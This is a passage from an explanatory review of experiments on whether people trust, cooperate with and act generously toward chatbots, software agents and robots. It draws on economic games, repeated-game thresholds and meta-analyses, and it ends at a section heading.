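# Trust and prosocial behaviour toward conversational and collaborative bots: what experiments and social biology show

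## What do researchers mean by trusting a bot or being kind to one?

People now share office work, negotiations and conversation with bots, meaning chatbots, software agents and robots in roles a person could fill. Economists and psychologists run experiments on whether people trust these partners and treat them well, and draw on evolutionary biology and neuroscience to explain the results. Much of the evidence comes from economic games, which are short encounters with fixed rules in which the players' choices determine how much money each receives. Trusting a partner and treating a partner well are separate in these games, and a finding about one may reveal little about the other.

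For example, an accountant deciding whether to let an AI agent on her team reconcile the supplier accounts, knowing that she will answer for its mistakes, is deciding whether to trust it. She hands the job over, it goes well, and she saves two hours. The next day she sees that the agent is stuck on a folder of badly scanned receipts in a job for another department. Sorting them would take her twenty minutes and earn her nothing. Whether she helps is a question of kindness, or more narrowly of returning a favour.

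### How trust, reliance and kindness come apart

The usual definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...", in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Something has to be at stake, so the accountant is not trusting the agent when it picks a font for her memo. Trust is also only the willingness to take the risk, so she might trust the agent with the accounts and still do them herself because the auditors want a human signature.

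Reliance means following a system's output or letting it do a task, whatever one feels about it. An accountant with an hour to her deadline may use figures she does not believe. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, note that people may report distrust of an AI system while still relying on it. Research on automation regards trust as an attitude, according to the review by Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, and reliance by recording how often people follow a system's advice, hand over decisions or stop checking its work. People can rely on a system too much (misuse) or refuse its help (disuse), and trust calibration means matching one's trust to how reliable the system is on the task at hand.

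Prosocial behaviour is voluntary action that benefits another, often at some sacrifice to oneself. It can occur without trust, as when the accountant sorts receipts for an agent she would never allow to handle the ledger. She might also trust the agent with the ledger every week but not help it by sorting the receipts. Reciprocity is returning good treatment with good and bad with bad. The accountant would be reciprocating if she sorted the receipts because the agent had helped her, or left them unsorted because it had botched her accounts.

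Cooperation means choosing the option that is best for both parties together, even though another might benefit oneself more. It looks like trust and often results from it, but Mayer and colleagues distinguished the two. Their example is an employee who works smoothly with a colleague he does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. The employee runs no risk, so his cooperation isn't evidence that he trusts the colleague. Predictability isn't enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict her reaction, but they won't risk bringing her any.

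Researchers dispute whether the word "trust" fits machines at all. Mayer and colleagues reserved it for a party that the truster perceives as acting of its own will. According to Yan and colleagues, researchers mostly deny that AI systems have intentions and conclude that trust in them concerns ability and reliability, not honesty or goodwill. Researchers also assume that a machine cannot reciprocate in any socially meaningful way, which Yan and colleagues consider increasingly outdated for language models, the text-trained systems behind current chatbots. Experimenters need not settle this dispute to study the behaviour. A person who asks a chatbot for investment advice and acts on it has accepted a possible loss because of a belief about the chatbot, and a game can measure how much the person is willing to risk.

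### Six games and the motives they mix

Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Games*, a guide to these methods, sort the motives behind a choice into selfish ones (greed, the wish to come out ahead, spite) and prosocial ones (altruism, fairness, concern for the players' combined payoff). Hardly any game isolates a single motive, but a game can rule out some explanations.

The dictator game leaves the least room for strategic motives. One player receives $10 and decides how much to give to a second player, who cannot reward or punish the choice. A gift of $3 therefore reflects unconditional concern for the recipient, though that concern could come from either altruism or a taste for fairness. In experiments between people, dictators give about 30 per cent on average, and roughly a third keep everything.

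In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the first player's offer. If the first player offers $2 of the $10 and the second accepts, they leave with $8 and $2. If the second refuses, both leave with nothing. An offer of $4 may therefore be generous or merely prudent. Someone who refuses $2 gives up that money to deprive the proposer of $8, out of a sense of fairness or out of spite. Offers average about 40 per cent of the total, and responders almost always reject offers below 10 per cent. Having the same person play both the dictator and ultimatum games helps show why they made an offer. Someone who keeps the full $10 as dictator but offers $4 as proposer made the offer to avoid a refusal.

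In the trust game, also called the investment game, each player starts with $10. If the first player sends $6, the experimenter triples it to $18, and the second player decides how much to send back. If the second player returns $9, the first ends with $13 and the second with $19. If nothing comes back, they end with $4 and $28. The first player may send money because they expect a return, but they may also like turning $6 into $18 for someone else. A dictator game in which the experimenter triples the gift separates these motives, because the recipient can't send anything back. Someone who sends $6 in the trust game but nothing in this dictator game was expecting a return. The second player in the trust game also chooses how much to give, as a dictator does, but may be reciprocating what the first player sent. People typically send half of what they have and get back 37 per cent of the tripled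 sum, which is slightly more than they sent.

The next two games look similar. In both, two players choose at the same time, and the amounts below are what one player earns.

| Game | Own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | $6 | $0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | $8 | $3 |
| Stag hunt | Hunt stag (cooperate) | $6 | $0 |
| Stag hunt | Hunt hare | $3 | $3 |

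In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does: $8 rather than $6 if the partner cooperates, and $3 rather than $0 if the partner defects. But two defectors earn only $3 each, while two cooperators earn $6 each. This is the simplest social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all do. A player may defect because she wants the $8 or because she fears getting $0, and we can't tell which from the choice alone. Thielmann and colleagues recommend adding a third option, withdrawal, which pays both players a fixed middling amount. A player who defects in the ordinary game but withdraws when she can probably defected out of fear. People cooperate with each other in about 47 per cent of choices, but the rate ranges from 5 to 97 per cent across studies, so a cooperation rate with a bot is hard to interpret without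 a comparison group of people playing each other for the same payoffs.

The stag hunt removes greed as a reason not to cooperate. The philosopher Brian Skyrms traced the game to a story in Rousseau (Skyrms (2001), *The Stag Hunt*), in which hunters who keep to their posts can take a deer, but one of them will run off after a passing hare. In the version Skyrms set out in a later book, a hunter can catch a hare whatever the others do but has no chance of catching a deer alone. With the payoffs in the table, a player who expects the partner to hunt stag earns most by doing the same, so exploiting the partner brings no gain. A player who hunts hare therefore doubts the partner or dislikes risk. Someone who cares only about expected earnings should hunt stag if the partner is more than 50% likely to do so, because a 50% chance of $6 is worth $3 on average, the same as the certain payoff from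 hunting hare.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Four players hold $10 each and may put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each dollar contributed produces two dollars for the group but returns only 50 cents to the contributor. If all four give everything, each ends with $20; if one gives nothing while the others give everything, that player ends with $25 and the others with $15. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a low contribution may come from greed or from the expectation that others will free-ride. People contribute around 40 per cent of their money on average. In many experiments, contributions collapse over repeated rounds, according to the entry on economic games in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

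Thielmann and colleagues report that people's choices in one game correlate far from perfectly with their choices in another. So a study that finds people stingy toward a bot in the dictator game does not show that they would refuse to trust it with an investment.

### When repetition makes cooperation pay

The accountant will meet the agent again on Monday, so future payoffs matter as well as immediate ones. A one-shot game ends after a single encounter, while a repeated game lets the same two players continue. In the usual laboratory version of a repeated game, the computer starts another round with a fixed, known probability, called the continuation probability, δ.

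The prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs, and Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, use the customary letters for them:

- T, the temptation, for defecting while the partner cooperates ($8 in the table);
- R, the reward, for mutual cooperation ($6);
- P, the punishment, for mutual defection ($3);
- S, the sucker's payoff, for cooperating alone ($0).

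The game requires T > R > P > S. Theorists usually also require 2R > T + S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

Now let the partner follow the harshest rule available, known as Grim: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever. Against Grim, cooperating throughout brings R in every round, worth R/(1−δ) in expectation. Defecting at once brings T and then P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

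R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The numerator is what a player gains in the current round by defecting, and the denominator is the temptation payoff minus the punishment payoff. For the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (8−6)/(8−3) = 0.4. If the chance of another round is one half, cooperating is worth $12 and defecting $11. If the chance is one quarter, cooperating is worth $8 and defecting $9, so a player who cares only about money should defect.

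No harsher threat exists in this game, so below the threshold two purely self-interested players cannot sustain mutual cooperation. Above it they can, but they may not. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled experiments between people and found that, once players had reached their seventh repeated game, about 49 per cent cooperated on the opening move above the threshold and about 14 per cent below it. One reason for the shortfall is that players who doubt their partner have reason to worry about S, which the formula leaves out. A stricter condition requires cooperation to remain the better choice when the partner is equally likely to follow Grim or to defect always. It puts the threshold at (T−R+P−S)/(T−S), which is 0.625 for the same payoffs.

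Cooperation with a machine above the threshold may be plain self-interest, so any kindness has to show up elsewhere. To remove every other reason for cooperating, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told people that they were facing a computer program playing Grim. The payoffs were 120, 75, 30 and 15, which put the threshold at 0.5. Subjects should have cooperated always or never, depending on δ, but only between 1 and 3 per cent did so without error. At a continuation probability of 0.1, where cooperating loses money, 10 per cent of one student group and 26 per cent of an online sample still opened with cooperation. About half of each group also cooperated at least once after they had defected, when the program was bound to defect for the rest of the game and cooperating could only lose them money. This is hard to interpret as kindness, because they knew the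 other player was a program.

So some apparent generosity toward machines is probably error. Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) raised the same worry about games between people, because if participants also give money to a computer, giving in general may reflect confusion about the rules.

### Same behaviour, different label

If people cooperate more with a human partner than with a bot, the bot may have played worse, or people may have reacted simply to knowing it was a bot. To separate these explanations, experimenters keep the partner's behaviour the same and change only whether they call it a human or a bot. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, labelled the partners of 4,171 participants as bots or humans.

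The easiest way to equalise behaviour is to run the same program under both labels, but this means lying to everyone shown the "human" label. Duffy and colleagues describe a similar deception in a 1983 experiment. J. Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth told players that they would meet a different individual in each of three sessions, but the experimenter played every opponent, following a fixed rule.

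In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma online with 1,847 people, without lying to participants. One group played against each other. A second faced an algorithm that, at the start of each repeated game, picked a random person from the first group and copied what that person had done in comparable situations. A third faced an algorithm built to maximise its own earnings. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the label, because the algorithm's behaviour stays close to human. Comparing the last two shows the effect of changing how the machine plays, but less cleanly, because the instructions told people which kind of algorithm they faced, so the description changed along with the behaviour.

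Even in a perfectly designed experiment, a label may change how much a player cares about her partner, what she expects the partner to do, or both. In a one-shot game, she chooses before seeing any of the partner's behaviour, so her expectations depend heavily on the label. Over repeated rounds, she can revise them as she sees how the partner behaves.

### Kinds of bot, and real stakes

"Bot" covers quite different kinds of partner. A scripted program follows a rule written in advance, such as Grim or the more forgiving tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Experimenters like scripts because they can state them in full and hold them constant. A learning algorithm works out its own rule from experience. Blonski and colleagues trained their earnings-maximising player against their human-copying one, and it learned to distinguish 17 situations: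 the opening round, plus every combination of what both players did in the first round and in the most recent one.

Bots built on language models can also converse with participants. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and chatted with it either before every round or only at the start of each repeated game. The comparison group came from an earlier study of people playing people. Chatting with a language model is closer to ordinary use than playing with a scripted bot, but the partners in the two groups differed in what they said as well as in how they were labelled. Experimenters can also steer a language model with written instructions. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, a 2025 paper on generative AI in markets for expert services, describes one study that varied whether the instructions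 told the model to care about fairness, about cooperation or about itself.

Robots in the everyday sense have bodies, and people respond to their looks, voice and movement. Economists use the word more loosely to include software, such as the "robot opponents" used by Duffy and colleagues.

Experiments should use real stakes, whether the partner is a person or a bot. Anyone can claim on a questionnaire to be generous to machines at no cost, but Thielmann and colleagues argue that when pay depends on people's choices, pretending to be generous costs them money. How people are paid matters as well as how much. In an early repeated-game experiment with a programmed opponent, Roth and Murnighan gave a prize only to the best player, and Dal Bó and Fréchette list this among the possible reasons why cooperation there was lower than later data would predict. Experimenters using bots must also decide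 who, if anyone, receives the bot's earnings; in the experiment by Blonski and colleagues, the money stayed in the research budget. A bot's decisions can also affect how much people earn, but *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* notes that few experiments with language models have yet arranged this.

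## Do people treat bots as well as they treat other people?

On average, people trust bots about as much as they trust other people, but they are less generous to bots. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) quantified both findings in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. They searched the literature in February 2024 and found 162 studies that compared people's responses to a bot and a human in the same role. Both partners had to perform the task equally well, and only their voice and appearance could differ, so poorer work by the bot cannot explain a gap. Of these studies, 146 provided 468 results on 23 kinds of response, from how much people liked the partner to how much money they shared.

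### The size of the gap

Zhou and colleagues express each difference as Hedges' g, which measures the distance between two averages in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much people vary. For a study with two separate groups,

g = J × (mean with bot − mean with human) / pooled standard deviation, where J = 1 − 3/(4N − 9)

and N is the total number of participants. The factor J corrects for the tendency of small studies to exaggerate differences. With 164 participants, the average in this pool, it lowers the result by only half a per cent. A negative g means that people showed less of the behaviour toward bots. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

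Suppose people in a dictator game give a human $3 out of $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $2.50. At a g of −0.65, they would give a bot about $1.40. The two groups would still overlap a good deal. If gifts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person paired with a human would give more than one paired with a bot about 68 per cent of the time. At a g of −0.02, the figure would be 51 per cent.

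| Response | Hedges' g | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Subjective trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Strategic behaviour in games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Behavioural trust | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

Prosocial behaviour here includes sharing money in dictator games and adapting to the partner's perspective in a joint task. Moral engagement covers moral acts, moral intentions and guilt. Subjective trust is the trust people report on questionnaires. Behavioural trust is shown through actions, including relying on the partner under uncertainty and taking a risk, so it is broader than sending money in a trust game.

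The interval shows which average effects fit the data reasonably well. The intervals for prosocial behaviour and behavioural trust are far apart, so the contrast between them is unlikely to be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference between bots and people with how well they fit no difference. For behavioural trust, the data fit no difference about 13 times better. For subjective trust, the ratio was less than 3 to 1, so people may still report slightly less trust in bots.

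The estimate for prosocial behaviour rests on only nine studies, though they agree with each other fairly well. Zhou and colleagues searched only for peer-reviewed papers in English, and they tested for publication bias only where they had at least ten studies, so they did not test for it in prosocial behaviour or moral engagement. If researchers who found no gap in generosity were less likely to publish, the true gap is smaller than 0.65, so the evidence that people are less generous to bots is stronger than the evidence for the size of the gap.

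About 61 per cent of the variation in results for behavioural trust, and 77 per cent for subjective trust, reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. So although the average difference between trust in bots and trust in people is close to zero, people may trust bots less in some settings and more in others.

Zhou and colleagues interpret the pattern as showing that people value a capable bot as much as a capable human for what it can do for them, but value it less for its own sake. On this view, the accountant from earlier would hand her ledger to the agent as readily as to an equally capable colleague, but would be less likely to sort receipts for it.

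People's judgments of their partners give the interpretation some support. They saw bots as less capable of acting intentionally (g = −0.71) and held them less responsible for outcomes (−0.51). They also rated bots as less competent (−0.46), which is harder to reconcile with equal trust, since the partners performed equally well. Appearance accounts for much of the gap in perceived competence. It was −0.61 when the bot and the human looked different, but −0.17 and not statistically significant when they looked the same.

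People do show some concern for bots, though. Brogan's *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study* describes an experiment with Cyberball, an online game in which players throw a ball to each other. Participants tended to protect a bot that the other players had left out. Zhou, the lead researcher, and colleagues later noted in the meta-analysis that participants compensated the excluded bot less than people in other studies had compensated excluded humans.

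### Why games of strategy show so little difference

The figure of −0.09 for strategic behaviour is surprising, because many single experiments find that people cooperate less with machines. Karpus and colleagues (2021), for example, found that people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human but cooperated with it less. Researchers call this drop the machine penalty, a term that Anwar and Georgalos credit to *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024).

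Part of the explanation is how Zhou and colleagues sorted the results. They classed sharing in the dictator game as prosocial, and games in which each player has to anticipate the other's choice as strategic. In ultimatum games and repeated dilemmas, even a selfish player often has reason to be fair or to cooperate, so indifference to a bot could go undetected in these games even though it would show up in a dictator game.

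The strategic category also does not separate one-shot games from repeated ones. According to Anwar and Georgalos, the machine penalty is clearest in one-shot games without communication, so an average over both kinds of game would understate it. Zhou and colleagues did not test for such differences because the 13 studies varied too little to justify it statistically. They also included only two-partner interactions, which excludes public goods games played in groups.

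People may treat bots and humans the same in some strategic choices. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who gave up their own money to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans. If refusals of unfair offers follow the same pattern, including them would pull the average gap toward zero. However, earlier evidence on retaliation is mixed. In one exchange experiment, people saw coercive actions by a computer as less unjust than the same actions by a human, and retaliated less.

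The pooled estimate is also compatible with a modest penalty. If people cooperate with each other in 47 per cent of choices, a g of −0.09 corresponds to a drop of about 4 percentage points, and the lower end of the interval to about 9. An experiment of average size, with 82 people per group making one choice each, is far too small to measure a gap of 4 points. By luck alone, it could easily show bots receiving 20 points less cooperation than humans or 11 points more. We should therefore expect some experiments to show large gaps even if the average penalty is small. The pooled figure gives good reason to doubt a large machine penalty across all strategic games, but it doesn't rule out a substantial one in one-shot dilemmas.

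### Five decades of computer players

Economists had people play games with computers long before they became interested in how people treat machines. March (2019) reviewed 90 such experiments in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the earliest from the 1960s. Most used the computer as a tool, because a program does exactly what the experimenter wants. Economists also assumed that people would care little about a program's earnings, so they could use one to remove social motives from a game.

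Economists have used public goods experiments to test whether people contribute to a common pot because they care about the others or because they misunderstand the rules. Starting with a 2002 study by Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban, they had participants play alongside computers whose contributions copied those of people in an earlier session. Contributing more could not make the computers contribute more, and often nobody received the computers' earnings. Contributions were about half as large as in groups made up only of people. The economists attributed the remaining contributions to confusion, and later studies reduced them further by simplifying the game and its instructions.

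The half that disappeared suggests that concern for other people and hopes of reciprocity matter much less when the partners are machines. But it doesn't cleanly measure how people treat bots, because these computers could not respond to kindness and contributions to them usually had no obvious beneficiary. Even a very generous participant had little reason to contribute. March points out that the experimenter, who kept the computers' earnings, was a possible beneficiary that most researchers ignored.

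In early prisoner's dilemma studies, however, people cooperated more with a program playing tit for tat than pairs of people did with each other. They also cooperated more with it than with a program that cooperated at a fixed rate. In 1993, James Andreoni and John Miller found that participants who were told they had a 50 per cent chance of meeting a tit-for-tat program cooperated more than participants in sessions without any programs. People can thus cooperate more with a machine that reliably returns cooperation than with a stranger whose intentions are unclear.

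March concluded overall that people act more selfishly and more rationally with computers, and often learn to exploit them. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, participants who played a hundred rounds or more learned to take advantage of programs that played badly. They did so even against programs that were also learning, and with little information about how the programs worked. In one market experiment, however, people beat several simple learning rules but could not beat a program that imitated successful players. Beating an opponent in a zero-sum game isn't unkind, since the game offers no way to cooperate. These results are therefore stronger evidence of people's ability to exploit machines than of their willingness to treat them worse than humans.

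Chugunova and Sele (2020), in *We and It*, looked beyond economics to psychology, medicine, marketing and other fields. Their working paper covered 118 experimental studies, and the version published in 2022 covered 138 papers. They mainly found that people respond to machines with less emotion, whether positive or negative. In one experiment, participants who had delegated a task to an algorithm enjoyed a good result less, and were less angry about a bad one, than those who had delegated it to a person.

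Chugunova and Sele link this weaker response to less considerate behaviour. In one experiment, people shared less with machines than with other people in public goods, ultimatum and dictator games, and felt less guilty about exploiting them. They shared less even in the ultimatum game, where fear of rejection can lead people to make fair offers to players they don't care about. In another study, participants could earn more by lying about a coin toss, and more of them lied when they reported the result to a computer. On an experimental assembly line, workers were less productive when their teammates were machines, apparently because they felt less altruism and social pressure.

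This detachment also has advantages. Price bubbles were smaller in simulated stock markets that included machines, and people disclosed more uncomfortable information, including violence by an intimate partner, to a computer than to a person. People also still follow some social rules with computers. In experiments from the 1990s, they returned favours to computers, though most participants denied that computers deserved polite treatment.

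Neither review calculated an average effect, and many of the computer players March covered behaved differently from people. Zhou and colleagues largely removed this second problem by requiring equal performance. Their results support the older conclusion about selfishness when the choice is plainly about generosity, but support it much less when the choice involves strategy.

### How much people give to a robot

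In *Dictator game decisions with robot recipients*, Dev, de Kleijn and Mukherjee (2026) ran four experiments with a total of 451 students in India and the Netherlands. Each participant saw pictures of 18 commercially available robots, including a robotic dog, a surgical robot and the humanoid Sophia. For each robot, they answered 12 questions, such as how friendly it was, whether it could feel emotions and whether they would let it cook for them. They also decided how much of a sum of money to give it.

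In the first two studies, the money was imaginary, and students gave away 48 per cent on average. In the third, they played for €10 or ₹250. The experimenters picked one of each student's 18 decisions at random and paid out whatever the student had kept. The average gift fell to 35 per cent. In the fourth study, which also used real money, the experimenters first asked, "Would you like to give money to this robot?" Students said yes in 39 per cent of cases, and only then chose an amount. The average gift, counting refusals as zero, fell to 18 per cent.

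Dev and colleagues compare these figures with two meta-analyses of dictator games between people, in which the average gift was 28 to 30 per cent. Robots received slightly more than that in the third study and much less in the fourth. Neither result shows whether people treat robots differently from humans, because no one in these experiments could give money to a human. The student sample, the questions beforehand and making 18 decisions in a row could all have changed the amounts. The meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues is a better guide to the difference between how people treat robots and humans, because all its studies included a human comparison.

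The drop between the third and fourth studies shows how strongly the form of the question affects giving. A participant who has to type an amount may feel that the experimenter expects a gift, and a "no" button makes it easier to keep everything. Students who chose to give in the fourth study gave roughly 46 per cent on average, so the question mainly changed how often students gave. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to find out why anyone gives money to a robot, which has no material needs. People may give out of concern for the robot, out of habit, or to look generous.

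People also gave more to likeable robots, and likeability predicted the size of gifts better than how human a robot seemed or how willing people were to let it do household tasks. The robotic dog Aibo and the toy-like Miko 2 were among the most likeable, while Sophia was the most human-like. Whether someone gave anything at all depended more on the person than on the robot, as most people tended to give something to every robot or nothing to any of them. Indian and Dutch students gave similar amounts once the researchers had accounted for how the students saw the robots.

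### Do the findings apply to current chatbots?

Zhou and colleagues pooled studies published between 2003 and 2024. None used generative AI, because the few such studies they found did not meet their criteria. The bots followed fixed rules, used older machine learning or had a hidden human operator, a set-up known as Wizard of Oz. Most encounters happened only once, in a laboratory or online. Participants came mainly from Western countries, with some from East Asia.

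Some studies asked people to imagine a bot from a short written description, or vignette, instead of interacting with one. This affected several judgements. People rated imagined bots well below imagined humans on qualities such as empathy and attention to their needs (g = −0.71), but in live interactions there was almost no difference (0.08). They also held imagined bots much less responsible than humans for outcomes (−0.63), while the difference in live studies was smaller and not statistically significant (−0.19). Zhou and colleagues did not run the same comparison for prosocial behaviour, so it is unclear whether vignettes affected that estimate.

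Two meta-analyses suggest that customers react more negatively to automated agents than to humans, but that the difference is smaller than researchers had assumed, according to a summary in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026). One of them, *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026), compared customers' responses to robots, chatbots and algorithms with their responses to human staff. It covers 327 studies and 281,954 participants, according to Aalborg University. These data end in 2023, before most people had much experience with capable chatbots.

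Newer experiments give conflicting results on trust. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a donation with a language model or another person, or decide without advice. Participants rated the model as more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human adviser, but also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups, so people can report more trust in a chatbot than in a human without being more influenced by it.

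Other recent studies find less trust in AI. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports that partners showed less trust and cooperation when they knew ChatGPT was making decisions on a person's behalf. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleśkiewicz, 2026) describes a trust game with a representative sample of 400 US residents that varied how warm and competent the human or AI partner seemed. Participants trusted AI partners less than human ones overall, especially when the AI seemed cold.

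One experiment of this size does not overturn an average from 18 studies, particularly as those studies varied so much. But it suggests that equal trust depends on what the bot is like, and that performing as well as a human may not be enough. Generosity could also matter, because if people care less about a bot's earnings, they will send it less even when they expect it to return as much as a human would.

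## Do people hold back because they distrust bots or because they feel free to exploit them?

A person who cooperates less with a bot than with another person may expect the bot not to cooperate. Or they may expect it to cooperate and see a chance to profit from that, which researchers call algorithm exploitation. The experiments so far point mainly to exploitation, although people treat a bot better when they know its earnings go to a human.

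If the accountant from earlier won't share work with the agent because she distrusts it, a good track record should change her mind. But it won't help if she gladly lets the agent do her work and feels no need to return the favour, and it may even make the agent easier to exploit.

### A test that separates the two explanations

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine online experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. Each participant played one game once, with either an anonymous human or an AI, for a bonus of up to $2. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game. In eight of the experiments, participants also predicted what their partner would do.

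Their trust game is simpler than the one described earlier. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first player gets nothing. Handing over the decision therefore requires trust. The second player chooses after the first has already cooperated, so distrust cannot explain a decision to keep the 100 points.

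| Game and role | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Expected human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

First players trusted the AI as often as they trusted a human. Second players repaid a human 75 per cent of the time but an AI only 34 per cent, although they had expected humans and AIs to cooperate about equally often.

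In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at once, so distrust could reduce cooperation. Participants were slightly less likely to expect cooperation from an AI than from a human, but by the published counts, this accounts for only three or four points of the 13-point gap in cooperation. The rest comes almost entirely from people who expected the AI to cooperate and defected anyway. Among participants who expected cooperation, 71 per cent cooperated with a human and 54 per cent with an AI. Among those who expected defection, the figures were 17 and 16 per cent.

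In the game of Chicken, two cooperators earn 70 points each, a lone defector earns 100 while the partner earns 20, and two defectors earn nothing. Someone who expects the partner to defect therefore does better by cooperating, so distrust of the AI should have raised cooperation, but cooperation fell from 69 to 56 per cent.

People might also defect against a machine because they want to beat it. In the three games above, defecting against a cooperative partner brings both more money and a lead over the partner. The stag hunt separates these motives because defecting against a cooperative partner brings a lead but less money. In this version, two stag hunters earn 100 points each, a hare hunter always earns 50, and a lone stag hunter earns nothing. Someone who expects the partner to hunt stag must therefore give up 50 points to finish ahead. Cooperation with the AI was only 6 percentage points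 lower than with a human, a difference that could easily be chance.

So a strong desire to outdo machines can't be the main reason for the gaps in the other games, though a mild one could still contribute. In the stag hunt, getting ahead means giving up a point of earnings for each point of lead, so only someone who valued winning as highly as money would do so. In the trust game, a second player can get ahead without giving up any earnings, so even a slight desire to win would make them more likely to keep the 100 points. The stag hunt is also further evidence against distrust, which would have led more people to hunt hare with the AI.

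In the trust game, the second player might think that the first player was only after the 70 points and deserves no gratitude. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a Reciprocity game in which the partner has nothing to gain by being kind. The participant starts by handing the decision to the partner, who can either take a safe payoff or be kind and pass the decision back. If the partner passes it back, the participant either splits four stars evenly, at 50 cents a star, or takes all four. Among participants who reached this last step, 43 per cent shared with a human and 22 per cent with an AI.

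Those who took all four stars felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI. Only 68 people made this choice. The comparison may understate the difference in guilt, because those who would have felt worst about exploiting a human probably did not do it. But participants rated their feelings after choosing, so the ratings cannot show that a lack of guilt led them to defect. The result may also not hold in every culture. In a later experiment, people in Japan cooperated equally with humans and AIs and felt much the same about exploiting either.

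Some of the nine experiments are more convincing than others. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only lower cooperation with AI. With the more usual two-sided test, the gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken are not quite statistically significant. When the researchers described the AI differently in four further experiments, second players in the trust game still exploited it, but people cooperated more in chicken, partly because they exploited the AI less.

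The finding about second players is much better supported. *In bot we trust?* (2023), a preregistered experiment with 539 people, also found that second players repaid bots less than humans in a one-shot trust game. Their general attitudes to AI did not predict how much they repaid, which is another reason to doubt that suspicion of AI causes the gap.

### How much a partner's earnings have to matter

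The payoffs reveal how much a second player must care about the partner in order to repay. Suppose the player values each point that goes to the partner as much as w of their own points. Someone indifferent to the partner has a w of 0, and someone who cares equally about both has a w of 1. Repaying is then worth 70 + 70w, and keeping the money is worth 100. The player repays if

70 + 70w ≥ 100, which rearranges to w ≥ 30/70, or about 0.43.

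The player gives up 30 points so that the partner can have 70. On this reading, three quarters of people valued a human's point at 0.43 or more of their own, but only a third valued an AI's point that highly.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always takes 30 points from a player and gives the partner 70, so the threshold is the same whatever the partner does. If each person's w were fixed, their expectations would not affect their choice. But people who expected cooperation were about four times as likely to cooperate with a human as people who expected defection, and more than three times as likely to cooperate with an AI. This suggests that people care more about partners they expect to treat them well. Cooperative people may also assume that others are like them, which could explain some of the link.

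In the Reciprocity game, w has to be higher, at least 1, because an even split is worth 2 + 2w and taking everything is worth 4. It's hard to believe that 43 per cent of people care as much about a stranger's money as about their own. It's more likely that many of them thought they owed the partner something, or that an even split was fair, and that fewer people thought so when the partner was an AI.

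Karpus and colleagues suggest two reasons for this difference. People dislike having more than another person but may not mind having more than a machine. They may also see a human's cooperation as a sacrifice that calls for one in return, because the human could have acted selfishly, whereas a program that cooperates has only done what its developers built or trained it to do. Participants' explanations partly fit this account. Those who cooperated with an AI more often mentioned their own interests, while those who cooperated with a human more often mentioned mutual benefit.

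Exploiting machines also differs from how people treat human outsiders. People cooperate less with members of other groups, but earlier research attributes this to lower expectations of outsiders' behaviour. With AI, people cooperated less even though their expectations stayed the same.

### Repeated games with a bot that represents a person

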